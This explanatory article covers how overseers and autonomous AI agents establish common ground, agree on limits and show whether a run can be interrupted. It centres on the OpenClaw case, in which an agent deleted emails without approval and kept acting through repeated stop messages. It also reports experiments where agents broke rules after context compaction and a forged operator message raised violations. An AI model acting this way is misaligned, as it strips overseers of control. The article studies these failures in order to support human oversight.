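# How a human overseer and an autonomous AI agent keep a shared understanding of what the agent is doing and when it can be interrupted

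## What the overseer and the agent need to understand about each other

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a mail program, a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. A run can last minutes or hours. The overseer is the person who delegated the task and has the authority to redirect or stop the agent. While the agent works, the overseer usually does something else and follows its progress through messages. This oversight works only if the two agree on what the agent is doing, how far it has got, and when and how the overseer can interrupt it. Psychologists and engineers who study human teams worked on the same problem for decades before such agents existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

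### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer, acts without waiting for a prompt and connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running it on a Mac mini. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox, asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

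The agent began deleting. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts of 23 February and described her screenshot of the chat, which shows the agent's successive commands. One, labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on and whether the agent could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine. According to another user's reply, reproduced by PC Gamer, a bare "stop" would apparently have aborted the run, but Yue never sent that word by itself.

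The account and the diagnosis both come from Yue, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. She attributed the failure to context compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier parts of an agent's working text when space runs out. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. In a follow-up reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed something and had not yet figured this part out.

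Reports also differ on the damage. TechBriefly (2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails and Windows Central at "hundreds". *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), reported from Barcelona, quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, as referring to an "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the more careful wording "attempted to delete". The case is good evidence that an overseer can lose control in this way, but it is of little use for estimating how often that happens.

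Yue needed to know what the agent was doing, how far it had got and whether she could interrupt it. She had a fair view of its current activity because the commands appeared in her chat, although she still had to ask what they amounted to. Progress was harder to judge. The commands did not give her a count of what had gone, what remained and what could be recovered, and the disagreement among the reports suggests that the count never became clear. She knew least about whether the agent could be interrupted at that moment, by whom, through which channel and with what effect on unfinished work. Nobody disputed her authority to stop the run, but she had no message that would stop it and could not have found one by watching the commands.

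The agent needs a record of what the overseer has permitted and some way to tell whether her silence means that she approves, is busy or has not looked. If it takes her silence as approval while she takes its silence to mean that it is waiting, each one's silence will reinforce the other's mistake.

### How people establish that they have understood each other

*Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), is the standard account of how two people add to their shared knowledge. They use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties share and can each assume the other shares, and "grounding" for the work of adding to it. Their central claim is that saying a sentence does not complete a contribution to a conversation. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a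 car?", he says "yeah", and she then says no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask her the question until that exchange was complete.

A contribution therefore has a presentation phase, in which one party offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. When the presentation ends, the addressee may be in any of four states:

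- State 0: the addressee did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: the addressee noticed something but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: the addressee heard it correctly but did not understand it.
- State 3: the addressee understood what the speaker meant.

Yue's messages show why the distinction matters to an overseer. From her phone, she could not tell whether the model had never received "Do not do that", had interpreted it as referring to something else, or had processed it correctly without changing its next command. Each problem needs a different remedy. A clearer sentence might be enough if the model misinterpreted the message, but it would not help if messages were not reaching the model.

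Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood. If speakers assumed success whenever the listener didn't object, they would accept a great deal that they had little reason to accept. The evidence commonly takes one of three forms. Acknowledgements are signals such as "uh huh", "yeah" or a nod, which the listener gives instead of asking the speaker to repeat or clarify. A relevant next turn is a reply or action that makes sense only if the listener has understood, such as an answer to a question. Continued attention, the most basic form, means that the listener keeps looking at the speaker or stays on the line. If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no exchange could ever end. Continued attention and relevant next turns both avoid this problem. A relevant next turn does so because it also moves the conversation forward.

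With an agent, the relevant next turn is usually a tool call. If an agent is told to suggest deletions, and it produces a list and waits, that is better evidence that it understood than any statement saying so. Yue had excellent evidence by this standard, because she had seen weeks of correct turns on the test inbox, but all of it came from that inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. A nod is enough for gossip, but people take more care with content that has to be exact. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number the operator gave them word for word more than 70% of the time, and speakers broke long items such as addresses into short instalments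 and waited for each to be confirmed. The two parties can also hold different criteria, as in Clark and Brennan's example of a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old son has understood an instruction long after the boy is satisfied that he has. An overseer who delegates an irreversible action is in the father's position. The criterion that was good enough for "suggest some emails to delete" is too low for "delete them", but in Yue's run the agent went from suggesting to deleting without any new exchange.

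According to the principle of least collaborative effort, people also try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. This is why a speaker will offer a rough description and let the listener correct it when a perfect one would take too long to prepare. Clark and Brennan distinguish the speaker's effort in formulating and producing an utterance from the addressee's effort in receiving and understanding it. A model can write three pages about its progress in seconds, but the overseer needs much longer to read them and may stop doing so. A fuller report can therefore leave less in common ground than a short one, even if every line is accurate.

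### What the medium changes

The cost of grounding also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may or may not have:

- copresence: the parties share the same surroundings;
- visibility: they can see each other;
- audibility: they communicate by speaking;
- cotemporality: a message arrives roughly as its sender produces it;
- simultaneity: both can send at once;
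- sequentiality: turns cannot get out of order;
- reviewability: the receiver can go back to earlier messages;
- revisability: the sender can edit before sending.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six and email only the last two.

A chat window connected to a running agent resembles what Clark and Brennan called keyboard teleconferencing, which is cotemporal, sequential and reviewable. This resemblance can mislead the overseer into expecting a prompt reply, when a message to a busy agent may wait until the current step ends. People read meaning into a delay in live conversation, though they don't notice one in email. Four unanswered messages in three minutes therefore look like defiance, when they may only be waiting for the agent to finish a step.

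Without a shared view, it is also harder for the overseer to make clear which command they mean. Two people at the same desk can point at the screen and say "that one", but an overseer on a phone sees only what the software posts to the chat. "Do not do that" works only if the overseer and the agent take "that" to mean the same command, in a list that is still growing.

Reviewability causes the least obvious trouble. Clark and Brennan describe a written message as something either party can consult later. Yue could still find her instruction in the chat history, but if her diagnosis is right, the agent's working text no longer contained it.

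### What joint work requires beyond conversation

Conversation is a limited model for a task that runs for hours while one party is away. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), extended Clark's work to relay races, driving in traffic and football coaching, and then to the design of automation. They argue that joint activity depends on a usually unspoken agreement, which they call the Basic Compact. Each party agrees to give up some short-term goals for the joint one, acknowledge signals and show how it has interpreted them, look for and repair losses of common ground, and tell the others before dropping out. The parties have to keep renewing this agreement as they work.

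In one illustration, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he drives in convoy behind Alice, who does. If Alice has agreed to lead him, she slows down, avoids clever shortcuts and warns him before she turns off. If an intermediary arranged the convoy and neither driver is sure what the other agreed to, a few odd turns may convince Bob that Alice is lost, and he may leave while she circles back to look for him.

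Besides common ground, Klein and colleagues name two requirements. The parties must be mutually predictable, so that each can estimate what the other will do and how long it will take. Each is responsible for making its own actions easy to anticipate. They must also be directable, which means one party can deliberately change what the other is doing as conditions change. An agent can have one property without the other. Yue's agent became quite predictable once it had posted the comment about looping until everything old was gone, but none of her messages from her phone changed what it did.

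Klein and colleagues add that whoever sends a signal should judge whether the partner can be interrupted. They cite accidents that air traffic controllers helped cause by asking pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, after which the pilots missed critical steps. Both the overseer and the agent have this duty during a delegated run, since the agent's question may arrive while the overseer is doing other work, and the overseer's new order may arrive when the agent is halfway through changing a set of files.

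The most important failure here is the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, which Klein and colleagues gave that name because they consider it so common. Party A believes that party B knows something, but B does not know it and does not realize that it should. B therefore does not ask about it, and A takes the lack of a question as a sign that B knows. A then interprets whatever B does based on this false belief, and their misunderstanding grows until something happens that makes no sense.

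One of their cases resembles the situation of an overseer with several agents. A dispatcher noticed thunderstorms on the route of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, agreed a new route with the captain, got approval from air traffic control and turned to the roughly 30 other aircraft in his charge. The next control centre rejected the new route and put the flight back on the old one. The captain accepted, assuming the controller knew about the weather. The controller was not fully informed, and the dispatcher did not know the route had been changed back. The aircraft ended up south of the storms, circled until its fuel ran low, and flew through the front to land.

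Yue's case has the same structure if her diagnosis is right. She believed that the agent still had her instruction, and the agent's working text held no sign that anything was missing, so neither asked. The case also fits what Klein and colleagues call an unsignalled defection, where one party has left the agreement and the other believes it is still in force. They explain the breakdown as a mistaken inference about a four-rung ladder: attending to a message, perceiving its content, understanding it and acting on it. Inferring down the ladder is usually safe, because someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but inferring up it, from "I sent it" to "they understood it", is very risky.

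Most of the duties in the compact are functions that software can perform whether or not it intends to cooperate, such as sending a receipt or raising an alert when a standing instruction drops out of the working text. The compact can therefore still support oversight, although one could object that it presupposes parties who intend to cooperate and that it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. That doubt is a reason not to rely on the agent's goodwill. A colleague who has forgotten the details of an agreement will often remember that there was one and ask about it, but someone has to build that behaviour into an agent.

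### How an agent runs, and what its "understood" is worth

An agent of this kind consists of a model, which takes in and produces text, and a runtime, the software around the model. The runtime assembles a working text from the overseer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions, and passes it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to run a command or search a mailbox, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the working text and passes the updated text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message or something halts the runtime. The working text has a maximum size, the context window, and everything the agent reads counts towards it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that in Yue's run, the contents of a large inbox took up the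 same space that held the instruction not to touch it.

An "understood" from a model is weaker evidence than the same word from a colleague. The colleague also gives signs that are hard to suppress, such as a hesitation, a puzzled look or a question that reveals a misreading. A model has learned from human writing that people normally confirm instructions politely, and it can write a confirmation just as fluently when its later actions will not match. The colleague will also still remember some of the conversation an hour later. The model's confirmation is at best evidence about its working text when it replied, and the runtime may have rewritten that text several times before the decisive action.

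This argument is based on how the software works and provides no estimate of how often such confirmations are empty. The confirmations still have some value. An agent that restates a limit correctly has shown that the limit was in its working text and that the model could process it, which rules out the two lowest of Clark and Brennan's states and some misunderstandings. Klein and colleagues were doubtful about having people report back what they have understood. They thought the person who most needs to do this feels no uncertainty and so sees no reason to, and they put more trust in explaining the purpose behind a request. A runtime can require a restatement every time, which partly addresses that doubt. A restatement could have helped Yue only if it had come after the compaction.

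After the incident, Yue wrote to the agent that it had apparently been deleting her emails without approval and that she had been unable to stop it. Its reply, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, included the words "I violated it" and a promise that it would not happen again. Her message had already described the offence, so a model could have written the confession from that message alone, and the confession is not independent evidence of the cause. The agent also wrote the approval rule into its memory file, which effectively survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. The entry does not guarantee that the model will obey the rule, but Yue could open the file and check that the rule was there.

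## Agreeing on the task, the limits and the rules for interruption before the run

The best time to give an agent its rules is before it starts, when it hasn't changed anything and one more message can clear up a misunderstanding. Suppose an office manager wants an agent to tidy a shared folder of about 2,000 supplier invoices, and she first thinks of telling it to "archive the old invoices, but leave the open ones alone". That would be enough for a colleague in accounts, who knows what the office means by "old" and "open", but an agent has only that sentence and whatever else its runtime has put into the working text.

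### The opening exchange

The manager has to settle five matters before the run:

1. The goal, described as a finished state that somebody could check. Every invoice dated before 1 January 2025 is in the archive folder, except the open ones.
2. The permitted actions. The agent may read and move files in the invoice folder and read the payment ledger. It may not touch anything else.
3. The actions that need approval. Deleting a file, overwriting a file and writing to a supplier all wait for her explicit yes, and her silence does not count as one.
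4. Who may interrupt, and how. She and the bookkeeper may stop the run, using the stop button in the agent's window or the exact word that the runtime treats as a stop command.
5. Unfinished work. After a stop, every file stays where it is. The agent logs each move as it makes it, so the log is complete even if the agent can add nothing more.

Defining the third item by effects such as deletion is safer than using a word such as "risky", which leaves the definition to the model. The answer to the fifth item depends on the work. A half-sorted invoice folder does no harm, but a half-finished batch of payments may be worse than a complete batch or none, so the agreement should require the agent to finish or undo the batch.

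The manager cannot settle the fourth item by asking the model, because the runtime determines whether a message sent mid-step stops the agent, is queued or has no effect. She can read the documentation, or test the stop word while the agent does a harmless job such as listing file names. Such a test would have shown Yue which word stopped OpenClaw. The runtime can also enforce some limits itself. If the agent's account has no permission to delete files, the agent cannot delete them even if the model forgets the rule. The verbal agreement has to state the limits that permissions cannot easily express, such as the exception for open invoices.

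The agent then reads the agreement back, the manager corrects it, and the agent restates whatever she changed. It does nothing to the files until she tells it to begin.

### A bare acknowledgement and a read-back

The agent might reply, "Understood. I'll archive the old invoices and leave the open ones alone." This repeats her words almost exactly, so she cannot tell what the agent takes "open" to mean.

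Suppose instead that she has asked the agent to describe what it will do to which files. It replies that it will move the 1,460 invoices dated before 1 January 2025 and skip any file that is open in another program. She sees at once that the agent has misunderstood "open", by which she meant unpaid. It was about to move every old unpaid invoice into a folder that nobody in accounts looks at. She had been through all five items without noticing the ambiguity, because to her the word had only one meaning.

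She writes back that "open" means unpaid according to the ledger, and that the agent should leave any invoice missing from the ledger where it is and list it. The agent restates the part that changed, saying that 212 of the 1,460 old invoices are unpaid and 31 are missing from the ledger, so it will move 1,217. She knows roughly how many old bills the office owes, finds 212 plausible, and tells the agent to start.

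The useful read-back kept the exact date but restated the vague word in the agent's own terms. It also gave counts that the agent could get only by looking in the folder and the ledger, and that she could compare with what she knew independently. And it was short enough for her to read properly.

### Read-back and transfer of control in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, requires this exchange between pilots and air traffic controllers. The pilot must read back the safety-related parts of a clearance, such as runways, altitudes and headings, and the controller must listen and correct any discrepancy. Controllers can easily miss an error when they expect to hear the right value.

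The 1977 Tenerife collision, which killed 583 people, shows how the loop can fail at that point. A KLM crew waiting on the runway had clearance for their route but no permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added that they were now at take-off, which was a sign of the misunderstanding. The controller answered "OK" and then told them to stand by, but the KLM crew heard only the "OK" because a simultaneous transmission from the other aircraft on the runway obscured the rest.

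Two pilots sharing a cockpit use a related procedure to settle which of them is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a three-step exchange: the pilot handing over says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". This keeps the pilots from both flying the aircraft at once or, worse, each believing that the other is flying it.

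Several features carry over to agents: the receiver restates the content, the sender must check that restatement, and both can name the moment of handover. Once the manager has told the agent to begin, she should not touch the invoice folder, or she and the agent will be moving the same files. She hands over the work but keeps the authority to take it back, much as a captain does.

Each term in aviation radio phraseology has one meaning, so a word-for-word repetition is good evidence that pilot and controller agree. An instruction in ordinary language contains words with several possible meanings, such as "open", which the agent has to paraphrase to show how it understood them. A pilot will also usually have set the cleared altitude on an instrument by the end of the read-back, whereas an agent's read-back may exist only in its working text.

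### What the two sides have to tell each other

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues apply Clark and Brennan's theory to agents and list twelve communication problems. They drew the list from earlier research and their own experience building agents, and they offer examples instead of measurements. Five of the problems directly concern the start of a run.

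The user has to convey what the agent should achieve and which preferences it should respect. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. The agent also has to convey what it can do and what it is about to do. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot data from a public collection of leaf measurements, it plotted simulated data instead. The system could browse the web, but not from the command line where it ran its code, so a user who knew only that it "can browse" would have had the wrong expectation. Their list of questions an agent should answer about its abilities includes "Can the agent be interrupted without side effects?", but not who may interrupt it or through which channel.

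The fifth problem is how the user can verify that the agent has understood all this. Bansal and colleagues argue that stating a goal is not enough if the agent may misunderstand or ignore it, and that the user needs a way to check the agent's understanding as well as its plan. They also warn against asking about everything. If a user requests papers by "Peter Clark" and several authors have that name, the agent could ask which one is meant or pick the one the user has cited before. Questions tire people out, and a tired overseer approves things without reading them. But a question disrupts the work least before the run starts, and guessing from context is a poor substitute for asking about limits on irreversible actions.

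### Whether language models check their understanding

Early evidence gave little reason to expect that an agent will ask its overseer when something is unclear. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues compared models' replies with human dialogue. According to *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), they found that the models assumed common ground and produced fewer of the acts by which people establish it. Prompting the models for such acts produced more of them, but improved agreement with what people did at most minimally. In 2025, Shaikh and different colleagues measured the resulting failures in logged conversations between people and models.

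*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a joint task adapted from experiments on pairs of people. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and types instructions to a worker, who must rebuild it from a set of 24 pieces, some of which are hard to tell apart. Forty participants each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1. Half of the participants were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress.

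Pairs with the shared view rebuilt the pattern exactly more often, and the difference was statistically significant. In the earlier experiments, pairs of people who lost the shared view made up for it by talking more and asking for more clarification. But the pairs with GPT-4.1 who lost it used about as many words as the pairs who had it, and both the model as worker and people as helpers made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs. Most of their messages simply accepted what the other had said. In one exchange, a participant asked "is that right?", and the model answered that it could not see the board and went on to the next piece. In another, the participant had to tell the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

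An overseer who knows the desired result but cannot see the agent's workspace is like the helper without a view. Checking matters most in that position, but in this experiment it declined there. The study was small, and another language model, GPT-5.2, classified the messages. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the findings apply to GPT-4.1, which newer models have long overtaken. They also cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, in which adapting a model to show more of these conversational habits improved collaboration. Even so, making the read-back a fixed step is safer than relying on the agent to notice its own uncertainty.

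Many participants also found a useful workaround when the model mentioned the internal identifiers of the pieces. They adopted these identifiers and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". An agreement with an agent could use file names, dates and column headings in the same way.

### An editable plan compared with a reply in the chat

A read-back in a chat scrolls out of view, and the overseer can correct it only by sending another message and hoping that the agent combines the two as intended. The agreement can instead go in a document that both sides work from. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

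In Plover, one component writes a plan as a list of steps and another carries them out. The user can edit the list or ask for a new version, and her approval locks it before execution begins. A status bar shows whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked. Later changes appear as proposals beside the current plan, with the differences marked, and can alter only steps the agent has not yet carried out. The interface also displays "derived constraints", a short summary of what the system has inferred about the user's intent, which serves as a continuous read-back. In the invoice case, the manager could have found "skip files open in another program" there and struck it out.

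Venkatesan and colleagues tested whether a visible plan helps a person correct an agent's failures. They gave Plover, an agent whose plan the user can see and edit, 38 computer tasks that an earlier agent had failed. Without human help, Plover did not fully succeed on 26 of them. The first author then repeated those 26 tasks, correcting Plover with short written guidance, edits to the plan and marks on the screenshot. With about two interventions per task, results improved on 23 of the 26, including 17 that fully succeeded.

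These figures are weak evidence on whether an editable plan works better than a chat message at the start of a run, mainly because the experiment measured repairs to runs that had already gone wrong, not the quality of the first agreement. The person intervening had also helped to design the system, and Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. Nobody repeated the tasks with the same expert typing the same corrections into an ordinary chat. A second attempt may also succeed by luck. Plover had already completed 12 of the 38 tasks unaided, although the earlier failures came from a different system, so the comparison is rough.

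In the preparatory study, six people who had used similar tools before inspected and edited plans in an early prototype, and they struggled to form an accurate picture of what a proposed plan would do. An editable plan gives the overseer something specific to correct, but she still has to understand it. A list of steps may also omit the limits, the channel for stopping the agent and what happens to unfinished work, so these need their own place in the document.

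### How a long run loses an agreed limit

Context compaction can remove even a good agreement from the agent's context. The runtime typically has a language model summarize the earlier text, usually prompting it for the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. A limit such as "Leave unpaid invoices alone" fits none of these categories, so a summary such as "640 invoices archived, continue with the 2023 subfolder" can be accurate and let the work continue smoothly while leaving the limit out.

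Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a test mailbox and the same task and limit that Yue had set. After about 100,000 tokens (word fragments used to measure text length), the runtime compacted the history into a summary, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the limit, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions had summaries that omitted it.

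Wang and colleagues then tested 15 limits across ordinary chats, tool use and long research tasks. On average, the summarising methods kept 17% of the limits. Inserting these limits into conversations about something else may have given a summariser some reason to drop them as irrelevant, so they also examined 126 limits that occurred naturally in programming tasks. No method kept more than 28.6% of those. With one summariser on the tool-use conversations, marking a limit as important or stating that it applied for the rest of the session raised retention only from 24% to between 36% and 38%.

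*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do once a rule is no longer in their context. In nine simulated tasks, a rule forbade an action that the agent was later asked to take, such as emailing someone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rule while it was in their context. After one compaction they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for house rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not destroying a production database. An overseer's own exceptions are almost all house rules.

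The size of the effect depends on how short the runtime's summaries are. The violation rate was 7% when Chen allowed summaries of 300 words and 28% when he allowed 15. The summariser mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes such losses to rewriting the text, not shortening it, partly because replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many programming tasks as summarising did. But that finding doesn't measure whether limits survive, and shortening can be just as destructive. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none of the limits inserted at the start. Among the methods Chen compared, cutting off the oldest messages produced the most violations, while a method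 that always kept the oldest turn produced none. It is more likely that a limit survives if the runtime leaves the overseer's own messages intact.

### Pinning the agreement

The remedy is to store the limits outside the text that the runtime compresses and reinsert them word for word after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. It reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was only in the conversation.

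Chen compared pinning with a provenance prompt, which labels the material an agent reads as data so that the model doesn't mistake it for instructions. On the five house-rule tasks with three models, the violation rate after ordinary compaction was 40% with no defence, 43% with the provenance prompt and 0% with pinning. Labelling cannot restore a rule that the summary has left out. Placing the rule in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many runtimes exclude from compaction, also gave 0%, but not every overseer can edit that block.

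Wang and colleagues used a small model to choose what to pin. It reads only the user's messages and adds each limit it finds to a register, which the runtime attaches to every summary. The register contained between 90% and 95% of the limits. On questions that offered one compliant and one non-compliant answer, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. An overseer who has written out the five items and corrected the read-back can skip the extraction and pin the final version.

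A pinned rule is only text, and the model may disregard it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the limit in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Chen found that a forged message, which posed as an operator update and claimed to replace the pinned rules, raised violations from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered that only to 10%. The agreement should therefore specify a way to change the limits that is separate from the text the agent reads, such as a settings page that only the overseer can open.

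### Testing the agreement during the run

Good behaviour so far is weak evidence that the agent still has the limit. In the mailbox experiment, 75 summaries omitted the limit, but the agent deleted nothing in 47 of those sessions, so an overseer watching one of them would have seen no sign of trouble.

She can ask the agent, but a question like "You remember not to move unpaid invoices?" puts the limit back into the working text and invites a yes. An open question, such as which files the agent must leave alone and who may stop it, gives her an answer to compare with the written agreement. It is better still to ask about a concrete case, such as what the agent will do with invoice 1187, which dates from March 2024 and is listed as unpaid in the ledger. Wang and colleagues used questions of this kind, asking the model to choose between an action that respected the limit and one that broke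 it.

Any such question can also act as a reminder, so the agent may behave better than it would have without the test. A runtime can avoid this by asking the question on a copy of the working text and continuing the run from the original. It can also check pinned limits more simply, by comparing the text after each compaction with the stored version. Exact comparison is more dependable than using another model to judge whether a summary still implies the rule. When Chen tried several models as judges, pairs of them agreed only 62% to 83% of the time, and one marked every rule as lost.

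The test should come after every compaction and before the first action that would be hard to undo. An agent that passes once may still fail later, since violations in Chen's experiments rose from 0% to 78% over four successive compactions. If the agent fails, the runtime should hold it while the overseer restores the agreement and asks for a new read-back. She should then review the log from the last test the agent passed, because the agent may have been moving unpaid invoices since then.

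## Showing what the agent is doing and whether it can be interrupted

The agreement made before the run settles what the agent should do, but the overseer also has to know what it is doing when she looks up from other work. She wants to know whether the agent needs anything from her and what would happen if she interrupted it now. A status signal is any sign that helps her answer these questions, such as a coloured dot, a count or a line of text.

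### States the overseer can act on

A label such as "busy" isn't very useful because it covers situations that call for different responses. The eight states below differ in what the overseer may infer and what she can do next.

| State | What the overseer may infer | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent is carrying out steps, and she can interrupt it on the agreed terms. | Leave it alone, or pause, redirect or stop it. |
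| Waiting for the overseer | The agent has asked her something and will not continue until she answers. | Answer, or end the run. |
| Blocked | Something other than her answer is holding up the work, such as a server that is down. | Remove the obstacle, or decide how long to wait. |
| In an action that should not be cut short | An interruption now would probably do more damage than letting the action finish. | Wait until the stated end time, unless the action itself is the mistake. |
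| Paused | No new step will start until someone resumes the run, and the agent has kept its place. | Inspect the work, change the instructions, resume or stop. |
| Stopped | The run ended before the agent reached the goal, and no further action will follow. | Check what the agent left unfinished. |
| Finished | The agent ended the run itself and reports that it reached the goal. | Check the result. |
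| Unknown | Nothing about the agent's current activity. It may still be acting. | Look directly at the files or systems that the agent can change. |

Nothing moves on the screen when an agent is waiting or blocked, so the two labels are easy to mix up. If the interface shows a blocked agent as waiting, the overseer looks for a question the agent never asked. If it shows a waiting agent as blocked, she may wait for the agent to resolve the problem while it waits for her answer.

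An agent can take time to pause or stop after it is told to. The display should change to "paused" or "stopped" only when there is evidence from the runtime that the agent has done so. Until then, "working, stop requested" is more accurate, because the agent may still be changing things.

The state for actions that should not be cut short needs the most care, because it gives the agent a reason to carry on after the overseer has told it to stop. If the model could declare this state itself, it could keep delaying a stop order by declaring it for one step after another. Instead, the overseer should list such actions in the agreement, so that the runtime can set the state when it recognises one of them and show when the action should end. This state should warn the overseer about interrupting but not disable the stop button. If a batch of payments is going to the wrong supplier, she may well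 prefer the damage from an interruption to letting the payments continue.

The display needs a separate "unknown" state because otherwise the last label stays on the screen after the connection fails. An overseer who still sees "working" may be looking at a run that crashed an hour ago. An overseer who assumes that a lost connection means the agent has stopped may also be wrong, and that mistake is usually more serious.

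### What the current protocols express

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's runtime to outside tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both are open standards that carry status information, which an overseer's screen can show along with any information the runtime adds.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specifies an extension for tool calls that take minutes or hours. The server that runs the tool immediately returns a task identifier, and the agent's side checks the status at an interval the server suggests. The status is "working", "input required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". The server also reports when the task was created and last updated, and can include a free-text message. According to Vaswani's *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (2026), tasks were an experimental part of the core standard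 in November 2025 and became an official extension in the revision of 28 July 2026.

Some of these labels are easy to misread. "Completed" includes tool calls that ran to the end and returned an error, because "failed" is reserved for errors in the underlying message protocol. A display that showed a green tick for every "completed" task would mark some failures as successes. A cancellation request may not lead to "cancelled" either, since the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the work anyway. The standard's separate progress notifications don't work with tasks, so a progress count has to go in the optional message. The July revision also removed the method for listing tasks, so a runtime that crashes without having saved a task's identifier has no standard way to find out what is still running on the server.

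A2A defines slightly more states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks lists states for tasks that are submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected or in need of input, plus a value for an "unknown or indeterminate state". An earlier version of the A2A specification also describes a state for an agent that needs further credentials in the middle of a task, which is a common way of being blocked. The Google Cloud page calls the need for input an "interrupted" state, meaning that the agent is waiting for someone, but an overseer could easily think it means that someone has stopped the agent.

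A2A agents may push status updates to the other side, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists this as an optional capability. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, if an agent supports cancellation, the caller should expect no more updates about a task after sending a cancel request. Silence after a cancel request is therefore normal and doesn't show whether the agent has stopped.

Neither standard has a state for a paused run or for an action that should not be cut short. They also lack fields for who may interrupt, how soon an interruption would take effect and what it would leave unfinished, so a program can request a cancellation but cannot find out beforehand what it would do. Developers can put this information in the free-text message, but other programs can't reliably interpret it. An MCP status also describes only a single tool call. While that call is "working", the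 agent may be waiting for it, making other calls or asking the overseer a question, so the runtime has to work out the state of the whole run itself.

### Signals from the runtime and signals from the model

The runtime can derive much of the agent's status from events it already handles. It can report when it passed text to the model, which tool call it is running and for how long, and whether it is holding a call until the overseer approves it. These signals are accurate about the events but show little about their purpose. An overseer who sees "Running a command for 48 seconds" can't tell whether the agent is copying records or deleting them.

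The model can write a status line that explains the purpose of a command. A line such as "Copying the 2023 orders, then comparing the totals" is easier to understand than the command, and it includes the next step. But the line is a self-report and may be inaccurate. It can also be out of date. The model does not run while the runtime carries out a tool call, so if a command takes 20 minutes, the model's latest comment may be 20 minutes old. If the command hangs, the model cannot report it.

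It makes sense for the display to take the agent's state and the effect of an interruption from the runtime and the tools, and to let the model explain the agent's purpose and intended next action. The display should label this explanation as the model's. The overseer most needs to see both sources when they contradict each other, such as when the model has written "waiting for your approval" while the runtime is carrying out a command.

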